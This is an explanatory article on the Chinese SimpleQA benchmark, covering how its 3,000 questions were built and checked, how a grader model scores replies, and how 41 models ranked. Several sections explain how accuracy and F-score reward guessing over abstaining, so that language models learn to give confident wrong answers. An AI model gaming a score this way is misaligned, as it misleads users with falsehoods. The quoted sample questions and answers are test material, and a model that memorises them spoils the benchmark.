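# Chinese SimpleQA: a short-answer factuality benchmark for Chinese language models

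## What the benchmark measures and how it scores an answer

Chinese SimpleQA tests the factual knowledge of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has 3,000 short questions in Chinese, each with one brief answer. A team at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group released it in November 2024 with a paper, *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024). A revised version of the paper (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

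One question asks which ethnic minority mainly celebrates the Xiqian Festival, whose name means "westward migration". The reference answer stored in the dataset is the Xibe. In sample outputs that He and colleagues list on the benchmark's project page, OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that the festival belongs mainly to the Yugur. This is a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Because the Yugur are a real Chinese minority and the reply is fluent and shows no sign of guessing, a reader who did not already know the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

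### Why the questions are short

Hallucinations are hard to count in ordinary chatbot output. A one-page biography can contain dozens of factual claims. A checker has to separate them, look each one up, decide how to treat the vague ones, and decide how much one wrong date should count against thirty true statements. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems by asking only questions with a single short answer. Short-form factuality is accuracy on such questions. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gets short answers right also gets long ones right.

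OpenAI's SimpleQA is the direct model for the Chinese benchmark. *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) announced it on 30 October 2024, weeks before the Chinese version came out. It has 4,326 questions in English, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid annotators wrote the questions, each of which had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. An annotator could not ask "where" Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. The question had to specify a city or a company. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept only the questions on which the two agreed. The team estimated that about 3% of the dataset is faulty, based on a third annotator's answers to 1,000 of the questions.

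SimpleQA's annotators also looked at four answers from OpenAI models to each question and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A SimpleQA score therefore measures performance on questions selected for difficulty, not how often a model errs in everyday use. Chinese SimpleQA has its own difficulty filter.

The best-known earlier Chinese knowledge tests, C-Eval and CMMLU, have 13,948 and 11,528 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams. A model can guess the right option without knowing the answer, and it can't choose "I don't know". To measure how much the options help, He et al. used GPT-4 to turn C-Eval questions into open ones, filtered these down to 300, and gave nine models the same questions in both forms. Alibaba's Qwen-Max got 84.9% right with options and 66.8% without. ChatGLM3-6B, a much smaller model, fell from 47.7% to 19.3%. Lucky guesses need not explain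 the whole gap, since seeing the right answer in a list may also help a model recognise it. Either way, a multiple-choice score overstates how often the model could answer a user who asked the same questions without options.

### The three grades

A second language model, the grader model, compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. The grade definitions come from SimpleQA. The table shows illustrative replies to the Xiqian question.

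| Grade | Condition | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "The Xibe." |
| Incorrect | Something in the reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "The Yugur", or "Perhaps the Yugur, but I'm not sure" |
| Not attempted | The reply neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it | "I don't know." |

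Hedging does not change how an answer is graded, so a wrong answer with "perhaps" in front of it is still incorrect and a hedged right answer gets full credit. A reply that offers the right name alongside a wrong one is also incorrect. The Chinese paper defines an incorrect answer as one that contradicts the reference "even if the contradiction is solved", where "solved" looks like a slip for SimpleQA's "hedged". The grader instructions that Wei and colleagues print include a reply that names both of Barack Obama's daughters while expressing uncertainty, and it counts as correct. Another reply admits to not knowing the daughters' names but adds that Obama has three children, and it counts as incorrect because the added claim is false.

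The only expression of doubt that changes a grade is declining to answer. This keeps grading simple and stops a model from avoiding an incorrect grade by putting "possibly" in front of every answer. It also makes the incorrect grade broader than hallucination. The wrong answer "Perhaps the Yugur, but I'm not sure" gets the same grade as a flat assertion, even though it doesn't present a falsehood as fact and leaves the user better informed.

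### The figures, worked for one model

Three of the benchmark's five figures are the shares of questions in each grade. Write *c* for the correct rate, *i* for the incorrect rate and *n* for the not-attempted rate, so that *c* + *i* + *n* = 1. The other two figures are:

- correct given attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*)
- F-score = the harmonic mean of the correct rate and correct given attempted

OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest F-score in the paper. It answered 63.8% of the questions correctly and 24.0% incorrectly, and did not attempt 12.2%. Its "correct given attempted" score is therefore 63.8 / (63.8 + 24.0), or 72.67%. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of 63.8 and 72.67, which is 2 × 63.8 × 72.67 / (63.8 + 72.67), or 67.9%.

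The F-score is the harmonic mean of overall correct and correct given attempted, so it stays close to the lower of the two. This prevents a model from getting a high F-score by answering only the few questions it is surest of. If a model answered 1% of the questions and got them all right, its correct given attempted would be 100%, but its F-score would be about 2%.

### Knowing a fact and admitting ignorance

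These figures mix a model's knowledge, meaning how many of the facts it can produce, with its honesty, meaning whether it declines to answer when it can't produce the fact. A model that can produce few of the facts may still decline the questions it can't answer, while one that can produce many may make up answers to the rest.

The correct rate mainly measures knowledge, though imperfectly, since lucky guesses raise it and excessive caution lowers it. Honesty is reflected in how a model divides the remaining questions between "incorrect" and "not attempted". For example, o1-preview answered 24.0% of all questions incorrectly and declined 12.2%, so it gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. This ratio is not among the five published figures but can be computed from them, and it separates knowledge from honesty better than the F-score does. The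 not-attempted rate alone is a poor guide to honesty, because a model may also decline questions it could have answered.

Even the ratio does not distinguish an answer the model made up from an error it learned from its training text. If that text repeatedly linked the Xiqian Festival with the Yugur, a confident wrong answer would reflect bad information. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how confident the model was and how well calibrated it is, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

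Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. In the first, they asked the model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100%, grouped the answers by stated confidence, and checked the accuracy of each group. In a perfectly calibrated model, answers with a stated confidence of 75% are right 75% of the time. In the second, they asked the model the same question 100 times, with the usual randomness in its output switched on, and used the frequency of the most common answer as the implied confidence. If that answer came up 60 times, the implied confidence is 60%, and answers with that frequency should be right 60% of the time.

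The two methods can give different results for the same model. On the English questions, stated confidence was well above accuracy for all the models tested, but how often o1-preview gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct. He and colleagues used only stated confidence to measure calibration in Chinese. They also collected 100 answers per question on a sample of 50 questions, but to see whether extra tries raise accuracy.

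Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A model that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration also does not guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it should, because the calibration prompt always demands a best guess. The scoring rule matters when a model is free to say "I don't know" and can use its confidence to decide whether to answer.

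### What the F-score rewards

Since *c* + *i* = 1 − *n*, the F-score simplifies to

F = 2*c* / (2 − *n*)

Suppose a model guesses on a question it would otherwise leave blank, with a chance *q* of being right. Counted in questions, the guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator whether it is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator only if it is right, or 2*q* on average. Guessing therefore raises the F-score on average when 2*q* is greater than F, or *q* is greater than F/2. For o1-preview this threshold is about 34%, so an answer that is more likely wrong than right can still improve its score.

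How likely a guess must be to raise the F-score also depends on the model's current score. At an F-score of 20%, a guess with an 11% chance of being right raises the score, so the weakest models gain the most from guessing.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues give a milder warning, which they credit to the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. This is true of every model, but the actual break-even point is F/2, where F is the model's F-score. Because F cannot exceed 100%, the break-even point is at most 50%, and it is lower for any model without a perfect score.

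They also describe an alternative without the loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. Answering with confidence *q* then earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). This threshold is 50% when *p* = 1 and 90% when *p* = 9, and it is the same for strong and weak models. The drawback is that somebody has to choose *p*, and the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Chinese SimpleQA did not adopt this score.

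To see how far the rules differ, suppose o1-preview had answered every question it left blank and got 40% of those right. Its correct rate would rise to 68.7% and its incorrect rate to 31.3%.

| Scoring rule | As reported | With guesses at 40% | A guess pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | 63.8 | 68.7 | 0% |
| F-score | 67.9 | 68.7 | 34% |
| Penalty, *p* = 1 (points per 100 questions) | 39.8 | 37.4 | 50% |
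| Penalty, *p* = 9 (points per 100 questions) | −152.2 | −213.2 | 90% |

The guessing model scores higher under the first two rules, although it would give users about 30% more false answers. Under the last rule, even the real o1-preview scores below zero, which is the score a model would get for answering nothing.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation about scores to explain why hallucination persists. The argument has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

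Pre-training, the first stage, fits a model to a huge body of text. The model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date can only produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a newly pre-trained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Many SimpleQA questions ask for similarly isolated facts.

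Post-training, the later stage that turns the raw model into an assistant, could in principle teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because of how tests are scored. When a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a blank is never the best choice. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose models and training methods by such scores, so methods that reduce hallucination but also lower accuracy look like failures.

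A pair of OpenAI's own models illustrates the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives their results on the English SimpleQA:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but a lower F-score, at 24% against about 30%. Although the F-score has faults, this difference is a good reason to report more than the correct rate on either version of SimpleQA. The comparison does not show that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

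To fix this, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. They would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the same penalty score, but the model can now take the penalty into account when deciding whether to answer.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), tried this on the English SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this precaution reduced errors but lowered the score, so a developer judging by the score would have dropped it. When the prompt stated the rules, the precaution raised the score at every penalty they tried. At zero penalty,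 where abstaining has no benefit, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero under penalties of 3 or 9 points per mistake, so stating the rules in the prompt was evidently not enough to make them cautious. Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models of several sizes can learn to follow a stated confidence threshold.

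## How the questions were made, checked and graded

The 3,000 questions fall under six topics, which He and colleagues divide into 99 subtopics.

| Topic | Questions | Sample question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 623 | Which American educational psychologist proposed the concept of advance organizers? | David Ausubel |
| Life, Art and Culture | 602 | Which Italian sculptor made the Wall Street bull? | Arturo Di Modica |
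| Natural Science | 529 | What does U6 stand for in the fifth edition of the Chinese Library Classification? | Water transport |
| Engineering, Technology and Applied Sciences | 473 | Which Chinese scientist first developed a genetically modified fish? | Zhu Zuoyan |
| Society | 450 | In which country is the city of Tlaxcala? | Mexico |
| Chinese Culture | 323 | Which physician created the "Heng method" of regulating qi and blood? | Yan De |

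The "Chinese" in the benchmark's name refers mainly to the language. Only about a ninth of the questions come under Chinese Culture, which covers subjects such as opera, calligraphy and Taoism. The other topics include both Chinese subjects and non-Chinese ones, such as Tlaxcala and the Wall Street bull.

The subtopics are small, ranging from 17 questions on psychology to 51 on Chinese literature. With 17 questions, one answer changes a model's score by about six points, so rankings of models on a single subtopic are unreliable.

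### What counts as an acceptable question

The criteria closely follow those of OpenAI's SimpleQA. In the ACL version of the paper, He and colleagues list five:

- The question asks for a fact. Anything that begins "What do you think about" is out.
- It has one undisputed answer. "Who is the author of *Dream of the Red Chamber*?" fails, because opinions differ on who wrote the novel. The preprint's example is the year in which Zhu Qizhen, a Ming emperor, took the throne. He did so twice, in 1435 and 1457.
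- The answer doesn't change. The atomic number of carbon is fine, but the name of a country's current president isn't.
- The question is hard.
- Someone could have answered it by 31 December 2023, so that the test is fair to any model whose training text runs at least that far.

These rules make grading easy, but they also exclude much of what people ask chatbots about, such as current events and disputed history.

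### From encyclopedia text to finished question

The questions are based on text from sources such as Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. A trained model first discards passages that contain little information or are too specialised. GPT-4o then reads a passage, along with some handwritten examples, and writes a question and a reference answer. One example in the prompt pairs a passage about the 2022 football World Cup with a question about the score in the penalty shoot-out that decided the final (4–2). A second model reviews each question and answer and suggests changes, and GPT-4o rewrites them until they pass.

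In the ACL version, each pair then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4o checks the pair against the criteria and the subtopic. One of the rejected examples in its prompt asks where the martial artist Gao Yisheng came from, without specifying a city or a province.
2. GPT-4o reads Google and Bing results for the question. The pair survives only if the results support the reference answer and contain no conflicting one.
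3. Several language models try the question. If they all get it right, the team drops it as too easy.
4. Two annotators judge the question separately, and either can reject it. Each then looks up the answer and gives at least two supporting web pages from sources considered authoritative. If their answers differ, a third annotator decides.
5. The team compares the annotators' answer with the model's and keeps the pair only if the two fully agree.

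The team also screens the result for security risks and rewrites any question that closely resembles one already in its question database.

About 30% of the original 10,000 pairs survive. The two versions of the paper give the same totals but put the steps in a different order:

| | Preprint (2024) | ACL version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| First cut | Difficulty filter removes 3,690, leaving 6,310 | Checks by GPT-4o and search remove 2,840, leaving 7,160 |
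| Second cut | Checks by GPT-4o and search remove 2,840, leaving 3,470 | Difficulty filter removes 3,690, leaving 3,470 |
| After human review | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |

### Which models decided what was too easy?

The same counts are hard to reconcile with both orders. A filter normally removes fewer questions when another filter has gone first, because some questions fail both. The two counts can be the same in either order only if no question failed both tests, which would mean that none of the 3,690 easy questions had an ambiguous wording, the wrong subtopic or conflicting search results. The preprint is also inconsistent, since its list of steps puts the difficulty filter last and its paragraph of counts puts it first. The ACL version may have corrected the order without recalculating the counts.

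The versions also list different filter models. Both include GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The preprint adds GLM-4-Plus, a strong model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The ACL version instead adds DeepSeek-7B and Baichuan2-7B, two much weaker models with about seven billion parameters each.

This matters because a question is removed only if every filter model answers it correctly, so a single weak model can keep easy questions in the benchmark. Under the preprint's account, the benchmark consists of questions that at least one of four strong models missed. Under the ACL account, a question also stays if GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen all answer it correctly but a 7B model doesn't.

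The ACL list fits poorly with the published scores. Baichuan2-7B gets 12.5% of the final questions right. If it also got all 3,690 discarded questions right, it must have correctly answered about 58% of the 7,160 questions that reached the filter. A small 2023 model could do that only if most of the generated questions were very easy. The preprint's account requires only that four strong models all correctly answered the same 37% of the questions. That account seems more likely, though the scores aren't enough to show which is correct.

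The choice of filter also changes the gaps between models. If the ACL account is right and human review did not change the scores much, GPT-4o would have answered about 80% of the questions correctly before the filter and Baichuan2-7B about 58%, a gap of 23 points. The gap on the final set is 47 points, so the filter would have doubled it by removing questions that both models answered correctly. If the preprint is right, the filter instead put the four strong models it used at a disadvantage, since each of them lost 3,690 correct answers. A model not used in the filter, such as ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k, had probably answered some of those questions incorrectly and so lost fewer.

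### How reliable are the reference answers?

Chinese SimpleQA describes its dataset as high-quality. The human review partly supports this, since two people looked at every question and a third settled disagreements. But the checks are less independent than their number suggests.

GPT-4o wrote the questions, ran both automated checks, served as a filter model and graded the replies. It was also one of the 41 models tested. If GPT-4o misinterprets a passage when writing a question, it may well repeat the error when checking the result. The search results and the annotators should catch most such errors.

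An error in the encyclopedia itself is harder to catch, because GPT-4o copies it from the article, the search results may well include the same article, and He and colleagues name Wikipedia and Baidu Baike as authoritative sources for the annotators. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues partly addressed this problem by keeping a question only if its supporting pages came from at least two different websites. He and colleagues ask each annotator for two pages but mention no such rule. The search check also favours questions that a search engine can answer, which matters for experiments that give models search results.

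The prompts printed in the paper also contain examples that violate the benchmark's criteria. Two of them give "Who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics?" as a good factual question, but nobody could have answered it by the end of 2023, and it has no single answer because John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the prize. None of the printed prompts mentions the 2023 cutoff, so enforcing it was up to the annotators. The prompt for checking the criteria states that an answer naming several things fails, but it lists as acceptable a question about which two cities an expressway links to Wuhan.

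One of the sample questions may also have a wrong reference answer. "Yan De", the answer to the Heng method question, looks like the name of the physician Yan Dexin with the last character missing. A grader model would probably still accept the full name, but an error among twelve questions chosen for display would raise concern about the rest of the benchmark.

He and colleagues don't estimate how many errors remained after review, so it is unclear how common such slips are. Wei and colleagues estimated SimpleQA's error rate at about 3% by reviewing the 56 answers from the third annotator that the grader had marked wrong. They attributed 28 to mistakes by the grader or the annotator, and the other 28 to real faults in the data. In one case, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at the same exhibition in two different years.

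The Chinese set could be better or worse than that. If 3% of its labels were wrong, that would be 90 questions, while o1-preview, the best model in the paper, answered only 57 more questions correctly than Doubao-pro-32k, the second best. Wrong labels lower every model's score, so they may not change the ranking, but they make a lead of that size less convincing.

### What an audit of the English set found

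A second, more critical examination of the English benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), cut its 4,326 questions to 1,000 cleaner ones. Many of the problems involved a lack of variety. Removing questions that shared a source page reduced the set by 28.5%. Some annotators had evidently reused a formula, since 119 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

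The team at Google also looked for wrong and ambiguous answers. Of the 1,218 questions left by that stage, it removed 101 because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers too far apart. Together these make up 12%, four times OpenAI's estimate. The two figures aren't comparable because Haas and colleagues had deliberately kept questions in the earlier rounds that leading models got wrong, and a question with a faulty label is more likely than most to be among them.

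Removing the disputed questions raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 56.5. Haas and colleagues then added an acceptable range to many numeric answers, so that a model could be slightly off on the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle, for example, and still be marked correct. This raised the score to 58.4. Faulty labels and strict grading had therefore lowered the model's score by more than four points.

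The Chinese pipeline should avoid some of these faults. Its questions cover 99 subtopics, and the search check removes facts that sources disagree on. However, He and colleagues don't describe a limit on the number of questions per article or a tolerance for numeric answers. The models they tested tend to do worse on dates and numbers than on people's names. The researchers attribute this to hallucination, but strict grading of nearly correct answers could explain some of the gap.

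### Does the choice of grader matter?

GPT-4o graded all the main results. To test how much the choice of grader matters, He and colleagues also had four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, grade six of the tested models. The table gives the scores from their chart, plus the F-scores GPT-4o gave in the main results.

| Model under test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o, as charted | GPT-4o, F-score |
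|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 55.4 | 49.3 | 61.5 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 57.4 |
| Yi-Large | 50.4 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 55.7 | 47.3 | 51.5 |
| Baichuan3-turbo | 49.0 | 43.6 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| Doubao-lite-4k | 42.8 | 35.7 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 30.1 |

All five graders put the six models in the same order. The Qwen graders also place GPT-4o above Alibaba's own Qwen-Max, so there is no sign of favouritism. He et al. conclude that even a small model can do the grading.

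That is true of the ranking, but the scores vary a lot between graders. Doubao-lite-4k scores 35.7 when graded by Qwen2.5-7B and 49.8 when graded by Qwen2.5-14B. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grader.

The stable ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because He and colleagues picked the six models from different performance levels. Switching from the 14B grader to the 7B one widens GPT-4o's lead over Qwen-Max from 2.6 points to 6.6. A four-point shift could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

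The chart contains an error that makes GPT-4o look like more of an outlier than it is. The axis is labelled "F-score", but GPT-4o's bars match the correct rates in the main results. These bars are 4 to 11 points below those of Qwen2.5-72B. Using GPT-4o's F-scores instead makes the difference 3 to 4 points for every model. This consistency suggests that the Qwen bars are F-scores and that GPT-4o is a slightly stricter grader.

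Doubao-lite-4k's score may be the most sensitive to the grader because the model declines 31.2% of the questions. If a grader marked every "I don't know" as wrong, the model's F-score would fall from 43.4 to 36.7 without any change in its correct answers. Haas and colleagues found this kind of confusion in English when they had the grader mark the same replies ten times and read the ones whose grades varied most. The grader repeatedly had trouble with soft refusals, approximate numbers, and correct answers that included extra information.

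Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong, so their grades need to be compared with people's. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies to the English questions and disagreed with the grader on two. The nearest evidence for Chinese comes from a sister dataset, *Chinese SafetyQA*, for which Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had three experts grade two models' answers to 140 questions. They report over 98% agreement between the experts and GPT-4o. But their figures, 98.74% and 98.58%, exactly equal the F-score under GPT-4o's grades divided by the F-score under the experts' grades. These ratios show that the totals were close, but not how often GPT-4o and the experts gave the same answer the same grade, since mistakes in opposite directions would cancel out.

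### Datasets that reuse the recipe

Chinese SafetyQA applies much the same pipeline to 2,000 questions on subjects such as Chinese law, ethics and cybersecurity. Models almost never decline to answer them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 27.4% of Chinese SimpleQA unattempted but only 0.45% of this set, although it got 43% of the answers wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers collect a lot of training text on these subjects, so models have an answer to give even when it is wrong. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChineseSimpleVQA*, extended the method to pictures. Each of their 1,100 images comes with one question about what it shows and another about a related fact, such as which family a chestnut belongs to. GPT-4o's F-score was 80.4 on the first kind and 60.7 on the second, so recognising the object was often not enough to answer the related question. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues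 (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, used similar criteria to build KoLasSimpleQA, which covers nine languages and separates worldwide knowledge from local knowledge. A fact counts as local if its Wikipedia article exists in only one language. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's F-score was 95.3 for worldwide facts and 24.0 for local ones. The local score rests on only 96 questions, but the gap is too large to be chance. Chinese SimpleQA mixes both kinds of fact, so a model's overall score depends heavily on how many of each it contains.

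## What the scores of whole models show

He and colleagues tested 41 models and released the first results with the preprint in November 2024. Of these models, 17 were closed, meaning outsiders could use them only through the developer's service, and 24 were open for anyone to download. Newer models have since overtaken the leaders, but the results are still useful because they give all three grades for every model. The table shows results for seven models, in percent.

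| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 63.8 | 24.0 | 12.2 | 67.9 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 61.9 | 27.8 | 10.3 | 65.3 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 58.7 | 33.9 | 7.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 39.3 | 1.4 | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.4 | 44.5 | 7.1 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.2 | 71.0 | 12.8 | 17.3 |

Only o1-preview and Doubao-pro-32k reached what He and colleagues call the passing score, which appears to be 60% correct. GPT-4o missed it by 0.7 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance, since a different set of 3,000 questions would have given slightly different scores. For a correct rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or about 1.8 points either way.

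The margin of error is wider for the gap between two models than for a single score, because both scores can be off. It would be about 2.5 points if the models' mistakes were unrelated, but it is probably somewhat smaller because models tend to miss the same hard questions. o1-preview's lead of 1.9 points over Doubao-pro-32k may therefore be luck, but its lead of 4.5 points over GPT-4o is not. GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus are too close to rank, since GPT-4o has slightly more correct answers and GLM-4-Plus a slightly higher F-score. These margins account only for the choice of questions. Wrong reference answers and a different grader model could shift the scores further.

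### Chinese culture

Models can rank very differently on a single topic than they do overall. On Chinese Culture, Doubao-pro-32k had an F-score of 61.8, against 45.7 for o1-preview, 39.4 for GPT-4o and 28.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GLM4-9B, an open model from Zhipu with only nine billion parameters, scored 28.8, about the same as Claude, although Claude's overall F-score was nearly twice GLM4-9B's.

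This topic has only 323 questions, so the margin of error is over 5 points for a single score and nearly 8 for the difference between two scores. Doubao's 16-point lead over o1-preview is well outside that margin, but o1-preview's 6-point lead over GPT-4o is within it.

Chinese SimpleQA concludes that Chinese models are significantly better than OpenAI's on Chinese culture. That holds for the best Chinese models, but Baichuan3-turbo scored 32.3, below GPT-4o, and Yi-Large scored 41.1, below o1-preview.

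The share of questions about Chinese Culture also affects which model ranks first overall. On the other five topics together, o1-preview answered about 66.7% of the questions correctly and Doubao-pro-32k about 62.5%. If Chinese Culture made up a fifth of the benchmark instead of a ninth, the two models would have had the same overall correct rate.

The Chinese SimpleQA paper also credits o1-preview with a clear advantage in science and technology. But it led Doubao-pro-32k by only 1.9 and 3.4 points in those two topics, margins too small to be sure of with about 500 questions per topic. It led by much more on Society (9.3 points) and on Life, Art and Culture (8.9).

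### Different rankings in Chinese and English

He and colleagues compared the rankings of twelve models on Chinese SimpleQA and on OpenAI's English SimpleQA. All four Chinese models ranked higher in Chinese than in English. Doubao-pro-32k, for example, was second in Chinese but last in English, behind even GPT-3.5. GPT-4 dropped from third in English to ninth in Chinese, and o1-preview came first in both.

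Ranks exaggerate some of these changes, because a difference of a few points can drop a model several places when scores are close. GPT-4's F-score in Chinese was less than two points below that of GPT-4 Turbo, the model just above it in this comparison. But a rise from last to second is too large to be explained by close scores.

The two benchmarks differ in subject matter as well as language, so the comparison doesn't show that Doubao handles the Chinese language better. A model may do well on the Chinese set because its training data included more about Chinese subjects, because it recalls facts better when asked in Chinese, or both. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask the models the same questions in both languages.

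### Larger models know more

Within each family of open models, the larger ones scored higher. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family shows this in the most detail, with six sizes. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Qwen2.5 size (billion parameters) | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 12.0 | 17.3 | 27.9 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 50.2 |
| Wrong answers, as % of missed questions | 84 | 85 | 87 | 85 | 82 | 86 |

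On average, each doubling in size added about 7 points to the F-score, but size doesn't explain all the differences between models. Mixtral-8x22B, from the French company Mistral, scored 27.6, about the same as the much smaller 7B Qwen model. DeepSeek-7B scored 24.8, while Meta's slightly larger LLaMA3.1-8B scored only 17.7. The most likely reason is that the Chinese companies behind Qwen and DeepSeek used more Chinese training text, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

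The last row of the table measures honesty instead, as the share of a model's missed questions that it answered wrongly rather than declined. This share hardly changed as the models grew. The 72B model made far fewer errors than the 1.5B one because it missed fewer questions, not because it was better at declining the ones it couldn't answer.

### Do small models abstain more?

He et al. report that smaller models usually have higher not-attempted rates. They cite o1-mini, which declined to answer more often than o1-preview, and the smallest InternLM2.5 model, which declined more often than the largest. But in their own results, about as many model families show the opposite pattern.

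| Smaller and larger model | Not attempted (%) | Wrong answers, as % of missed questions |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-1.8B, 20B | 31.1, 7.7 | 67, 89 |
| Doubao-lite-4k, Doubao-pro-32k | 31.2, 10.3 | 51, 73 |
| o1-mini, o1-preview | 20.6, 12.2 | 66, 66 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 0.9, 1.4 | 99, 97 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, 70B | 8.8, 9.4 | 89, 85 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 67B | 13.2, 14.8 | 83, 74 |
| Yi-1.5-6B, 34B | 2.8, 5.8 | 97, 92 |

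Not-attempted rates barely differ within the GPT-4o and LLaMA pairs, but Yi-1.5-34B declined twice as often as the 6B version. Although o1-mini declined more often than o1-preview, this was because it knew less and so had more questions to decline, not because it was more cautious. When the two models didn't answer correctly, they were equally likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

Which company developed a model doesn't explain the pattern either. GPT-4o and o1-preview are both from OpenAI, but GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 97% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and o1-preview to 66%. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the gap.

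Abstention also varied by topic. o1-preview declined about 25% of the Chinese Culture questions but only 5% of those on engineering and technology. It answered fewer Chinese Culture questions correctly, and it also declined a larger share of those it didn't answer correctly, 42% compared with 18% for engineering and technology. These figures follow from the correct rates and the accuracy on attempted questions that He and colleagues plot for each topic.

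Doubao-pro-32k scored much higher than o1-preview on Chinese culture but showed nearly the same contrast, declining to answer 38% and 17% of the questions it missed. The questions themselves must therefore explain part of the difference. Perhaps an obscure opera or physician is easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a technical detail is. o1-preview may also have been able to detect some of the gaps in its knowledge.

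### The ranking when errors cost more

The F-score gives little credit for this kind of caution. The table applies the penalty score to the 2024 results, subtracting 3 points for each wrong answer (*p* = 3). It shows the top eight models, with their ranks among all the models in brackets.

| Model | F-score | Points per 100 questions, *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 67.9 (1st) | −8.2 (1st) |
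| Doubao-pro-32k | 65.3 (2nd) | −21.5 (2nd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.5 (8th) | −33.0 (3rd) |
| GLM-4-Plus | 60.9 (3rd) | −43.0 (4th) |
| Qwen-Max | 57.4 (5th) | −49.7 (5th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.7 (6th) | −58.4 (6th) |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 (4th) | −58.6 (7th) |
| Doubao-lite-4k | 43.4 (17th) | −59.6 (8th) |

Claude rises from eighth to third because it declined to answer about half of the questions it didn't get right. Doubao-lite-4k did the same and is level with GPT-4o, which gave 23 more correct answers and 7 more wrong answers per 100 questions. The scores of the last three models in the table are too close to rank them.

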